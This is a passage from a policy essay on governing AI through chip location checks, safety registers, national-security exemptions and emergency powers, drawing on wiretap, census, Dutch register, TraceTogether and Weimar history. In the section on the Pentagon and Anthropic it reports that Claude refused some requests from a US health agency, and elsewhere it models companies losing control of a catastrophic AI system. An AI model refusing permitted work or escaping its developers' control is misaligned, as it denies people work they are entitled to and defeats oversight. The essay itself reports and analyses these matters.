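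Barr was right that the choice is between degrees of risk, but small differences in risk add up when many companies hold the access for a long time. Suppose each of nine carriers has a 99 per cent chance of keeping intruders out of its wiretap system in any one year. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one carrier fails within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99.5 per cent it is about 36 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. Hundreds of interception systems have run for decades with few known break-ins, but others may have gone unnoticed. The Greek tapping might never have been discovered if some text messages hadn't gone missing.

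After Salt Typhoon, the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. Law enforcement had spent a decade seeking exceptional access to this kind of service.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

AI chips raise a similar question because Congress may soon require a way for officials to check where the chips are. The original bill, Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (introduced in May 2025), would have required exported AI chips to carry location verification within 180 days of enactment. It would also have required exporters to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

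Cotton's bill also ordered a study of further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips. The Commerce Secretary would then have to require any that he judged appropriate. A feature that modifies a chip's functionality could easily be a kill switch, and that version of the bill did not rule one out.

The House version is more cautious. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June, gives the Secretary a year to issue the rules. Exporters could comply through inspections, certificates from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, or the timed replies to trusted servers described earlier. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States or chips not meant for data centres. The later study no longer mentions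 workloads or changes to a chip's functions, but it still covers "any other method" the Secretary thinks would prevent unauthorised use.

This version also says that nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch". The Secretary may still decide to require one, because the clause doesn't forbid it and another clause leaves his existing export powers untouched. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill, therefore overstates the clause by describing it as an explicit prohibition. Congress could make it one by barring the Secretary from requiring a kill switch under this or any other export law.

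### Is a location check a way in?

Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, answered the proposals in August 2025 with a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer compared such features to Clipper and argued that building a weakness into hardware helps hackers. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and demanded that Nvidia explain any backdoors. It published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that it did. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its alarm may have been partly commercial, but even an unproved suspicion can reduce sales.

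Supporters answer that a location check isn't a backdoor. The Action Fund says that software under the owner's control could locate a chip to within about 50 miles without reading its data, seeing its work or slowing it down. Clipper, by contrast, was designed to expose the content of calls and needed new hardware. The supporters are right on this narrow point, because somebody who took over a well-designed location check would learn roughly where some chips were, much less than the Athens intruders got.

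The critics' better argument is that attackers could exploit the system around the check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that a flaw in the mechanism could let them find chips in military or other sensitive systems, or even disable them. The exemption for chips in the United States helps only if manufacturers also leave the new code out of those chips. A thief who could sign firmware updates could do far more than find a chip, but that danger already exists. The added risk comes from the new code and the additional people who would handle it.

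The records may be a more tempting target than the chips. According to the Action Fund, location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. Yet Huizenga's text lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply that information. A foreign spy service that obtained the record could learn where America's allies keep their computing power and which smuggling routes officials hadn't noticed, much as the wiretap records could reveal whom the FBI was watching.

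The table compares what the authorities would get from each kind of access with what a thief might get.

| Access | What the authorities get | What a thief might get |
|---|---|---|
| Phone interception | Calls and call records of approved targets | Anyone's calls, or the list of targets |
| Clipper | The key to a suspect's calls | Every user's calls, with both sets of half-keys |
| Location check | A chip's rough position | The same |
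| Record of chips and users | Who holds which chips, and where | A map of foreign computing power |
| Licence needed to run a chip | The power to let a chip stop working | The power to disable many chips, or keep smuggled ones running |

The last row now has a real example. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He wants it because the current Act would allow a smuggled chip to be located but not disabled. His plan supports the critics' fear that a location check will lead to a stronger control. It also shows that the stronger control would need its own law, so legislators could accept the location check and still reject the licence requirement.

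Nvidia's position has shifted too. Foster says its representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could of course do what the Act requires (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). In March, Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November, Nvidia said that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software checks where each chip is and whether it is genuine, so that export officials can audit it. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

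Nvidia has distinguished hardware backdoors from software features that the user controls. The distinction is technically sound, but a provider that has to run the software to do business doesn't control it in the ordinary sense. The provider's customers now have to trust Nvidia and the US government, even though Congress hasn't passed the Act.

### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. The action record on FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS* gives the same count. The vote was almost certainly recorded, since the action record gives both the method and the result.

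Supporters then tried to add the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stalled. By November the Senate version included the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had discussed the measures with legislators but had not endorsed them.

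A scandal at Nvidia increased support for chip restrictions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for alleged chip smuggling, and US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House favoured adding chip restrictions to the final bill and that revised wording was circulating. The clause on kill switches could therefore still change.

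The outcome was undecided on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 per cent. But another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the final text of last year's bill after Huang met President Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

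### Testing it in public

Experiments could settle some of the facts that supporters and critics dispute. Before the rules took effect, the government could give independent teams working chips and a copy of the location system, and pay them to attack the system. The teams would try to fake a chip's position, use the location check to reach the chip's data or controls, and steal the records. If a competent team has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular flaw, ten such teams working independently have about an 89 per cent chance that at least one will find it.

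Huizenga's text would require something close to this, but late. The report due 210 days after enactment must cover feasibility and cost, with advice from security experts. The bill leaves the analysis of new vulnerabilities, and of how easily somebody could tamper with the mechanisms, to a later study due up to a year after the first rules. Congress could require that analysis earlier and make the Secretary publish the results once manufacturers had fixed the flaws. The current draft would let him put the worst findings in a classified annex.

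The tests should also measure how long an intrusion goes unnoticed. A team could secretly enter the system with the permission of a few senior officials, look up chips it had no reason to see, and record how long the operators took to notice. If they took months, as Vodafone did, the system wouldn't be ready to hold the locations of the world's AI chips, however hard it had been to break into. Critics would have much less reason to expect a repeat of the Athens wiretapping if the operators noticed within hours and could say exactly which records the team had read.

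## Do registers built for safety get turned to other uses?

Even if a chip register is secure against intruders, the officials who run it can use it for purposes its founders never mentioned. Critics call this function creep, the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than those that justified it. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

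The word "imperceptibly" distinguishes creep from an open change of purpose. Koops argues that creep is worse than ordinary innovation because nobody acknowledges that the change is big enough to need discussion. European data protection law makes a similar distinction. According to *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), an organisation must state its purpose before it collects personal data, and can use the data for another purpose only if that purpose is closely related to the first or has a separate legal basis, such as consent.

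A lawful change of use can still be a bad one. The European Union created the Eurodac database to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. Legislators have since openly proposed using it to control illegal immigration more generally. The campaign group EDRi criticises this proposal in *Eurodac database repurposed to surveil migrants*. An essay from the AI Now Institute goes further than Koops and argues that repurposing is a normal part of how algorithmic systems work. If so, the designers of a chip register should expect somebody to want to use it for other purposes.

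### The American census

Under the US census law of 1929, officials could use people's answers only for statistics and never to harm the people who gave them. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began publishing counts of Japanese Americans. It then gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, along with figures for small districts, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal. The government interned about 120,000 people.

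The maps did not name anyone, but an officer who knows that 14 Japanese Americans live on a block can find them by knocking on doors. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson call such figures mesodata, meaning statistics for areas small enough that someone can act on them. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), they point out that confidentiality laws usually protect only records that identify individuals.

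Officials also wanted the names. In 1939 the Justice Department proposed opening individual census returns to the FBI and military intelligence, but the Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, helped defeat the plan. The Roosevelt administration forced him to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, his successor, J.C. Capt, was working to lift the restriction on sharing individual returns, according to Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*. He succeeded in March 1942, when the Second War Powers Act let any agency request the bureau's records for use in the war. In August 1943 the Secret Service, which was investigating threats against the president, asked for a list of the Japanese Americans in Washington and received fewer than 80 names, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported.

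Congress changed the law openly, but officials hid how they used it. The bureau denied for decades that it had released any names, and it had no record of doing so. Anderson and Seltzer found proof in other files, including those of the Commerce Department's chief clerk (Scientific American's *Confirmed*). The wartime power lapsed in 1947 and the 1929 rules came back into force, which protected people in later censuses but not those who had already lost their homes.

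### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a register that followed each resident "from cradle to grave". Its founders promised simpler municipal administration and better social research. It recorded religion, which seemed harmless under a democratic government.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940 and put the civil service under its supervision. In 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with Jewish ancestry to register. J.L. Lentz, the Dutch head of the population registration office, quickly adapted the existing system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. Officials stamped a "J" on Jews' identity cards, so any policeman could check whether a passer-by was Jewish. Of about 140,000 registered Jews, the Germans deported 107,000 and murdered about 102,000, according to the German history-education site Lernen aus der Geschichte.

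Seltzer and Anderson give death rates of 73 per cent for Jews in the Netherlands, 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The register can't explain the whole difference, because the countries also differed in how the Germans ruled them and how early resistance began. Better evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, probably because more of them avoided registering.

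Little else limited the harm during the occupation. Resistance members set fire to Amsterdam's register in March 1943 but destroyed only part of it. After the war the Dutch removed religion from the register, which protects people against any future government, including an invader, because the register no longer holds that information.

This was hardly creep in Koops's sense, since the occupiers announced what they wanted. In Rwanda the change took much longer. Belgian colonial officials used a register in the 1930s to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, under a policy that favoured Tutsis. The system was still running in 1994, when the organisers of the genocide used it to help find and kill Tutsis.

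### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore introduced the TraceTogether app in 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The minister in charge said it would serve only that purpose, and the government published the app's source code. In January 2021 officials disclosed that police had already used its data in a murder investigation (Fortune (2021)). The Criminal Procedure Code had given police access to the data from the start, but the minister said he hadn't thought of that law.

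The government had wanted 70 per cent of residents to join TraceTogether before it relaxed restrictions further, and enrolment reportedly reached that level two weeks before the disclosure. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, the opposition leader, Singh (2021), told parliament that some Singaporeans thought officials had held the news back, while others blamed carelessness.

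Parliament then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for officials who misused the data. The limits applied regardless of any other law, and officials had to delete the data once the pandemic was over (MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from the digital ministry). Singh said he would personally prefer the data to be used only for contact tracing, but that his party was prepared to support the bill because it protected privacy better than the existing law.

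The limits seem to have held. The home affairs minister, Shanmugam, said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that police had requested the data only once, for the murder. MDDI announced in *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) that officials had deleted everything except the data from that case. Both claims come from the government. Even if the limits held, the episode suggests that a promise about a register can't be relied on until lawyers have checked which older laws already apply to it.

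### China's filing rules

China has the closest existing thing to a register of AI developers. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They submit the company's name, the type of service and algorithm, and a risk assessment. In August 2023 the government extended the duty to generative AI services offered to the public. Their developers also submit their rules for labelling data, their lists of blocked keywords and the questions they use to test the model.

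A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that these tests must cover, including discrimination, violations of privacy, and content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Developers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Because safety and political obedience count towards the same result, if officials rejected a model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had given dangerous advice or an unwelcome answer about the Communist Party.

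The Chinese government made political control a purpose of the rules from the beginning, so this isn't function creep. But it does show that a safety register would need little change to serve political control as well, since a later government could keep the forms, deadlines and staff and just add questions.

Less is known about the effects. The regulator said that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, so the rules haven't stopped companies from releasing models. The public lists leave out test results and refusals. Chinese chatbots avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but other censorship laws would require that anyway. The safety benefit is just as hard to measure. The rules also have a gap, because a laboratory doesn't have to file a dangerous model that it keeps for its own use.

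### What a chip or developer register would reveal

A register for preventing an AI catastrophe would cover machines and companies, so it could not identify an ethnic or religious minority as the Dutch register did. But a hostile government would still find some of its likely fields useful.

| Field | Why a safety authority would want it | What a hostile government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, number and type of chips | To see who could train a frontier model | Which rivals and universities are gaining strength |
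| Address | To inspect | Where to send police, or cut the power |
| Customers renting the chips | To find a developer who owns none | Which newspapers, parties and campaign groups use AI, and how much |
| Date and size of training runs | To check them against a limit | When a competitor will have a new model |
| Purpose and training data | To spot dangerous research | Who is studying corruption, or using banned texts |
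| Responsible staff | To reach somebody in an emergency | Whom to threaten, arrest or recruit |
| Licence history and test results | To check that a developer obeys the rules | A pretext for refusing the next licence |

Governments can already learn some of what a register would record from customs records, tax returns and electricity bills. A register would give them the most new information if it named data centres' customers and described their work. That could expose dissidents, many of whom rent a little computing power even though few own a data centre. To limit this, an authority could list only customers who rent enough to train a frontier model. Chips that report on a training run without revealing its content would also reduce the need for the register to describe training data.

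Removing names would protect the large owners much less. If a province has only two data centres and the authority publishes the province's total, each owner can subtract its own chips and learn how many its rival has. A government could identify both owners from the data centres' addresses alone.

Census officials can also protect people by surveying only a sample or by deliberately swapping details between records. Either method would ruin a chip register, because an authority looking for one secret stockpile needs the register to be complete and accurate. Splitting the data is more promising. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey whose organisers stored answers and names in separate files and kept the "bridge" file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. An AI authority could do the same for small customers and ask for a customer's name only when that customer's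 use crossed a threshold.

A register that identifies people only on request would still need a rule about when to ask, and somebody could loosen that rule. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for AI agents in China, warns that an authority allowed to trace people for serious crimes might start tracing them for civil disputes and routine surveillance. The paper treats this as a governance problem that no technical protocol can solve.

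### Registers that have kept to their purpose

Famous abuses are a poor guide to how often registers are misused, because registers that officials used properly rarely get written about. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases of misuse or attempted misuse, six of them connected with the Holocaust, and warn that the twentieth-century cases may not be representative. Ten cases would mean a rate of 50 per cent if there had been 20 registers, and 5 per cent if there had been 200.

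Nuclear-material accounting is a counterexample. Under agreements from the early 1970s, most countries report their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the figures. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets, and a country can object to a particular inspector. Iran has accused the agency of passing information to Israel but hasn't proved it. Inspections can still be misused, however. The American press reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used a separate United Nations commission, which was disarming Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

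The nuclear accounts may have stayed within their purpose partly because they record amounts of material rather than information about people. Governments also already know the figures they supply, so the accounts give them no new power at home. A chip register could record equally few details, but it would still give a government new information about its own citizens.

US statistical agencies also have a mixed record. Early in the twentieth century, the census director refused his cabinet secretary's order to show manufacturers' returns to regulators, and the cabinet sided with the director. In the 1920s, Ethelbert Stewart, the commissioner of labor statistics, reportedly told a congressional committee that he would burn his records if it subpoenaed them. But officials used the 1910 census to prosecute men who hadn't registered for the draft in the First World War (Anderson and Seltzer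 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*).

Business returns are the nearest parallel to a register of AI developers, and companies successfully defended the confidentiality of theirs, though they seem to have accepted the sharing of their data for war production. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against confidentiality in a dispute over an antitrust case against the St. Regis Paper Company, and Congress restored the protection within a year. Large AI developers could probably win a similar fight, but a small campaign group listed as a customer in the same register would have much less influence.

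### Measuring how common it is

To find out how often function creep happens, researchers would have to choose the registers before knowing whether their uses had changed. They could take every national register that a group of countries created in one decade, record its legal purpose, and follow it for 20 years. If ten unannounced changes of use occurred among 100 registers in that time, the rate would be 0.5 per cent a year, and a register that lasted 30 years would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one such change. Researchers would need to count announced changes separately. They would also need to measure harm separately, since a case like the Dutch one matters more than a hundred misdirected parking fines.

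Comparing registers with different rules would show which safeguards prevent other uses. Researchers could compare modern registers that have a deletion date, limited data fields or an outside inspector with registers that have none of these. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) similarly compared 21 countries or areas, and every Dutch municipality, to test whether registration was essential to the Holocaust or only useful.

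They would also need to count the requests that officials refused, and they couldn't rely on the register keeper's own files. A 1942 executive order told agencies to notify the Budget Bureau whenever they asked for confidential census data for statistical work. Within 96 days, agencies had made at least 31 such requests, and the Budget Bureau's head of statistical standards had written to remind them of the rule. Once the requests became routine, agencies often went straight to census staff. A chip register should therefore record each search automatically and send a copy to someone outside the authority, who could publish how many requests each agency made and how many were refused.

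## Do the controls bind the state that imposes them?

A log of every search protects people only if the law applies to the agencies most likely to search. Many AI rules contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military, intelligence or security uses. Such an exemption can let a government build what it forbids everyone else to build.

### What the exemptions leave out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. An intelligence service can therefore scan a crowd for faces without the limits the Act puts on the police. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells one system to both soldiers and civilians must comply with the Act, and so must police who borrow a military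 system.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has a looser exemption, which covers activities "related to the protection of" a country's national security interests. That could easily include a system with many civilian uses. Countries using the exemption must still respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes national defence entirely and most research on systems not yet in use, so it would rarely apply to a frontier training run.

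The United States has no general AI statute, but the White House sets rules for federal agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from its budget office requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. The memorandum doesn't cover AI used as "a component of a National Security System". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives examples of such systems, including those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as an integral part of a weapon, but the term doesn't cover the Pentagon's payroll software.

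President Biden issued separate rules for these systems in October 2024. The rules banned a few uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but let agencies waive some safety requirements for other risky uses. Because the rules were executive policy, a later president could change them without Congress.

### Why governments want separate rules

In Europe the reason is partly constitutional. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so EU legislators have little power to regulate it. National parliaments could still write their own rules.

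Secrecy is a more general reason to exempt military systems. A public report on a targeting system's weaknesses would help the enemy, and a register entry showing where the system runs might too. Governments also need to act quickly. An army under missile attack can't wait three months for a civilian regulator to approve a software update.

These are good reasons for a different procedure, but they don't show that a defence programme needs a different limit. An inspector with a security clearance can keep test results secret, and a law can let commanders act first and face review within days.

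Defenders of exemptions also point to the oversight that security agencies already have, from parliamentary committees, inspectors general, special courts and legal reviews of new weapons. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. From 2006 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, repeatedly allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2009 it found that the agency had been breaking the court's rules and restricted its access to the records, but it kept approving the programme. Opponents were able to challenge the programme in the ordinary courts after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, a basic objection that the secret court had missed.

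### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, thinks AI will make this kind of oversight harder. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its developers often can't explain, and the outer box is the classified world in which security agencies use it.

Government secrecy and the opacity of AI systems each make the other harder to overcome. A senator on the intelligence committee may learn that an AI system has marked a man as a threat, but not why. A computer scientist who might be able to find out has no clearance and doesn't know the system exists. Deeks worries that nobody will be able to tell whether the government's decisions are lawful and competent, or make officials justify them.

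She doesn't want to publish military secrets. In a 2023 article for Lawfare, she suggested treating the riskiest security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to congressional committees. This would make someone answerable, although a president who wanted to misuse a system would readily sign the approval.

Military officers have their own reasons to demand reliable AI, since they don't want to shell their own troops. That demand helps make the systems work properly, but it does much less to restrain surveillance, because a surveillance system can work perfectly and still be aimed at the wrong people.

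### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Where the law exempts the state, a supplier's contract may be the only AI-specific limit left. The US military has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Those terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the terms, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

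In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

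Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation on 3 March was narrower, using two statutes to exclude Anthropic from defence systems and contract work. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its products removed within 180 days.

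The Pentagon's main argument is about who decides how the military operates. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that this authority belonged to the president and the American people rather than "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses. Officials also doubted that Claude would work when needed. It had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned its use in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With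 Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon's spokesman said it had "no interest" in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD).

Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the overseas operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

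Hegseth is right that voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the rules for AI don't cover security agencies. US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without warrants, and AI could combine such records into files on millions of people. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law. That would also answer the complaint that a company had imposed them.

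### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had written most of their justification after announcing the decision, and that they had dropped their claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

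The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, which was enough under the statute. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries. She said a contractor could now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

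| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing first | Yes, given the urgency and a later chance to reply |
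| Result | Permanent injunction against the wider bans | Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its systems and contracts |

Both rulings can stand because the statutes are worded differently, but the judges disagree about why the government acted. Lin's account fits the insults in the public announcements and the late paperwork. The appeals court's account fits the timing just as well, because the deadline for accepting the contract term fell on the day of the announcements.

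On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December, so both earlier rulings stood.

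The Washington ruling could affect more than Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply-chain risk. The ruling also creates a problem for Forethought's proposal to train military AI to refuse illegal orders. No model can tell illegal orders from lawful ones perfectly, so a supplier that added such refusals without the Pentagon's agreement could lose its contracts when its model refused a lawful order. Suppliers would face much less risk if Congress or the Pentagon required the safeguard.

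### A halt that exempts defence projects

Suppose a country bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations but exempts defence projects. Before the ban, the leading company trains on 200,000 chips, four rivals have 100,000 each, and a defence programme has 50,000. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations would take the defence programme just over three years and the leading company under ten months.

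The ban leaves the companies with 600,000 chips and no large runs to use them on. They use most of them to serve customers and run smaller experiments, but rent 150,000 to the defence programme. The programme now has 200,000 and can also finish in under ten months. The number of chips available for large runs has fallen by 69 per cent, but the biggest run is as fast as before.

Many of the researchers go where the chips are. Those who can get a security clearance join the programme, where they can't publish their work or warn the public about it. Most foreign researchers can't get one, so some go abroad and take their knowledge of safety with them. The companies' models stay near the limit, while the programme builds on copies of them and keeps the results. A company might also win a defence contract and keep training in its own building. A clause like the EU's would at least apply the civilian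 rules if the company later sold the result to the public.

The ban's effect on risk depends on whether the companies would have failed independently or together. Suppose each of the five companies had a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a catastrophic system, while the defence programme was too far behind to be dangerous. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year was 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, and the ban lowers the risk as long as the enlarged programme's risk is below that. But if the companies all used similar methods and would have failed together, the risk was only 2 per cent, which a hurried programme with no outside inspectors could easily exceed.

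| What the exempt programme does | Misalignment risk | Who gets the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its 50,000 chips and accepts outside tests | Falls, because the largest runs take years | Nobody soon passes the companies' existing models |
| Rents the freed chips and accepts outside tests | Falls if the companies' failures would have been independent | The programme |
| Rents the freed chips and refuses outside tests | May rise | The programme, and nobody can check it |
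| Pays the companies to train for it | Hardly changes | The companies with contracts |

A supporter of the exemption could argue that the country needs some insurance because foreign armies won't stop. That is a serious argument if other countries are carrying on. But a rival that can't inspect the programme has to assume it is running at full speed, which gives the rival a reason to carry on too, so the exemption could help cause the danger it is meant to insure against.

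A narrower exemption would let the programme keep its work secret and adapt existing models for military use, but not train above the limit. Inspectors with security clearances could check the chips. The programme would lose some military advantage if foreign rivals broke the limit, so the government might want the right to withdraw once it had evidence of a breach.

### Testing separate oversight

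An outside team with security clearances could check whether a defence programme's separate oversight is good enough without publishing military secrets. The team would take systems that the programme's own reviewers had approved and run the tests that civilian developers face. If it kept finding serious faults that the reviewers had missed or accepted, the exemption would be making people less safe. If it rarely found any, across many systems and several years, the case for leaving oversight to the reviewers would be strong.

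Reviewers need power as well as skill, and someone outside the programme's chain of command has to be able to stop it. Approval rates alone don't show whether that person is doing the job. Critics of the surveillance court pointed out that it approved nearly every application, but in 2013 the court reported that, over three months, its questions had led to substantial changes in about a quarter of them. An AI overseer could publish the same kind of count, along with the number of projects it had stopped, without describing any project. Researchers could later compare those counts with declassified records to see what the overseer had missed.

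## Do emergency powers stay temporary?

Even if a halt applied to the government's own laboratories, the officials who ordered it might never lift it. The power to order a pause is a form of emergency power, and governments have used such powers often enough to leave a record of how readily they give them up.

Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* (2022). These rules normally cover who may declare an emergency and on what grounds, which powers the declaration grants, how long the emergency lasts, who can renew it, and whether a court or parliament can end it early. One weak rule can make the others useless, as happened in Germany.

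### Article 48 in Germany

Under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution of 1919, Germany's president could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and personal liberty, if public order was seriously endangered. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, which could revoke his measures by majority vote. The constitution set no time limit on these measures and left the details to a later law, which parliament never passed.

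Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, used Article 48 more than 100 times, often against armed uprisings. The republic survived his presidency, so the article may well have saved democracy in those years, although it later helped to destroy it.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's tax and spending plans, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by emergency decree. The Reichstag voted by 236 to 222 to revoke the decree, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a revised decree before a new Reichstag could meet. In the September election the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. By 1932 rule by decree was normal. The Reichstag passed five laws that year, while Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees.

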